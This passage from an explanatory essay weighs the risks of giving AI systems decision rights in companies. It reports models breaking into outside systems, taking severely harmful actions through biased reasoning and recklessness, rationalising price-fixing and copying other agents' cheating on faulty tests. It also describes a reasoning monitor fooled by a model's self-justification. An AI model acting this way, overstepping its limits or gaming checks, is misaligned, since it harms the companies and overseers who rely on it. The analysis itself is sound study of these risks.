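- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 also broke into outside systems. Anthropic has studied this case less closely.

Anthropic identified two faults, biased reasoning and recklessness. A model with the first interprets evidence in ways that justify what it is doing, and a model with the second keeps trying to finish the task even if that could cause harm. An AI that had to win a contract might similarly persuade itself that it was fair to use a leaked copy of a rival's bid. In an earlier business test, Claude Fable 5 rationalised price-fixing, which it had previously called unethical.

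The incidents are a poor guide to how often this would happen in a company, because the testers had asked for an attack and the models ran without the safeguards in Anthropic's released products. Anthropic searched about 481 million other records of model activity and found no cases as serious. In Anthropic's simulation of the Mythos 5 exercise, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. That is a large improvement, but 30% would still be alarming in an AI that has a company's bank details.

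In the same assessment, other copies of Mythos 5, shown the same evidence without the preceding work, were much more likely to recognise that the systems were real. But one type of monitor, which read the model's reasoning, would have missed the incident because it accepted that reasoning and concluded that nothing was real. A company that uses a second AI as a check should therefore give it the evidence rather than rely on the first AI's explanation.

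### Many companies may make the same mistake

If most companies use a few similar models, an error in one model will affect many companies at once. An economy copes better with scattered failures than with simultaneous ones, so widespread reliance on the same AI makes a crisis more likely. This objection applies to advisory AI as well as to joint and autonomous AI, because directors at ten companies who follow the same bad advice will all make the same mistake. Board recruiter Mark Freebairn told Birchall that AI could also cause groupthink within a board.

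Suppose each of ten banks has a 5% chance of a ruinous mistake in any year. If their mistakes are unrelated, the chance that at least five fail in the same year is less than 1 in 10,000. If all ten follow one AI model that has a 5% chance of making such a mistake, the chance that all ten fail together is 5%. Each bank's risk is 5% in both cases, so no board has much reason to choose a different model.

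Companies already copy one another and hire the same consultants, so their mistakes aren't independent even when people decide without AI. A regulator could encourage banks to use different models, though this would help less if the models were trained on much the same data.

Errors can also spread between AI agents that work together. Vaid connected 256 agents in a network where each saw six neighbours' work, and planted one agent that always cheated. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Rejecting bad work only partly fixed the problem. An AI reviewer caught 171 of 172 cheats, but about a third of the agents that then saw the cheats still cheated.

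Warnings between AI agents reduced cheating more when they came early. In teams with one cheater, 61 of 80 agents cheated if nobody objected, 12 did after one warning from an honest agent, and 2 did after two. But once an automatic check had accepted the cheat, 82% cheated even after a warning. A company that runs a team of agents should therefore let them raise concerns before it approves any work, and perhaps remove rejected work from their shared records.

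Most of these experiments used a single OpenAI model, and all involved programming with a faulty test. On the networks' second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied an accepted cheat in 84 attempts and reported the faulty test every time. Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats more often than an OpenAI one, so companies shouldn't assume that one developer's models are always safe. The results concern agents that share records, which is common within a company but much less common between competitors.

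### People can manipulate AI

Anyone who wants a particular decision can try to influence what the AI reads. They can also practise on a copy of the AI in private until they find text that works, which they can't do with a human director. An AI with decision rights would therefore be an attractive target. An AI that only advises can be manipulated in the same way, but the manipulator also has to convince the directors.

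Larcker and colleagues expect executives to test their proposals on AI before submitting them. If an AI also makes the decision, executives may be testing on the same system that will decide, and could rewrite a bad proposal until it passes. If each rewrite had an independent 5% chance of approval, the chance that at least one of 60 would pass is 95%.

People can also be swayed by flattery, bribes and misleading figures, and an AI can check a supplier's claims against thousands of invoices. A company can make it harder to rehearse proposals on its AI by keeping the AI's instructions secret and recording every version of a proposal. But this is difficult if the executives who make proposals also run the AI. Larcker and colleagues also warn that an AI with access to a company's confidential data gives hackers more reason to break in.

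### Human skill may fade

People learn judgment by making decisions and living with the results. If AI makes the decisions, or does the analysis behind them, people get less practice and may be unable to spot the AI's mistakes or take over when it fails. This objection applies most strongly to full autonomy, but even an advisory AI can weaken directors' skills if they stop working through problems themselves.

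Human skills may start to decline before AI takes over. Kulveit and colleagues describe "anticipatory disinvestment", in which people stop investing in human abilities that they expect AI to replace. A company that expects AI to handle purchasing in three years has little reason to train buyers today. This could affect boards much later, because many directors are former executives who learned by running smaller businesses. If AI makes the decisions in those businesses, fewer people will have the experience to supervise it.

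Directors who use AI could plausibly lose skill, but nobody appears to have measured whether they do. Some skills also no longer matter much, such as a finance director's ability to do long division by hand.

Companies can keep people in practice with only a small increase in errors. If an AI gets 5% of routine purchases wrong and people get 15% wrong, letting people decide one purchase in ten raises the overall error rate from 5% to 6%. This works badly for boards, because a board that makes ten major decisions a year would practise on only one. Directors would get more practice if they recorded their own views before seeing the AI's, which also reduces over-reliance on the AI.

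### Which objections could better AI remove?

One way to separate the objections to letting an AI decide is to ask which would remain if it never misread evidence, broke a rule or fell for a trick.

| Objection | With an AI that makes no mistakes | What a company would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Reckless or dishonest conduct | Gone | Evidence that it has gone |
| Incomplete instructions | Mostly gone, because the AI would ask when unsure | People available to answer |
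| Manipulation | Mostly gone | Reliable records for the AI to read |
| Shared errors | Gone, but companies could still all make the same move | A plan that allows for competitors' choices |
| Fading skill | Worse | Regular practice without AI |
| Nobody to answer for decisions | Unchanged | A named person who is responsible |
| Contested goals | Unchanged | A fair way for people to settle them |

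Companies that use AI can lose money by all making the same decision, even when the AI's analysis is correct. Suppose ten airlines use AI to find a route that has room for one more airline. If all ten start flying it, they will all lose money. To avoid this, each airline's AI would have to predict what the other airlines will do, and those predictions would depend on one another.

A better AI makes the loss of skill worse because people have less reason to check its work and therefore get less practice at checking. It also wouldn't fix the lack of accountability. Even a perfect AI would sometimes take a good risk that turned out badly, and the people who lost money would still want someone to explain why it was worth taking.

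A developer can also remove a fault without being able to confirm that it has gone. Anthropic's pre-release tests did not reveal behaviour as severe as that in the incidents. The company had never set its models a security exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signals about whether it was real. A board has far less expertise and access than Anthropic, so it would struggle to distinguish a reliable AI from one that has not yet encountered the situation in which it fails. Companies may therefore have to keep treating recklessness as an objection for some time after developers have largely fixed it.

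How much the lasting objections matter depends on the decision. They are weak reasons to keep AI from renewing the office insurance, because nearly everyone agrees on the aim and an office manager can answer for the result. Closing a factory raises problems of both contested goals and accountability. A human veto would help there if the directors had enough time and information to use it, because employees could then ask them why they hadn't.
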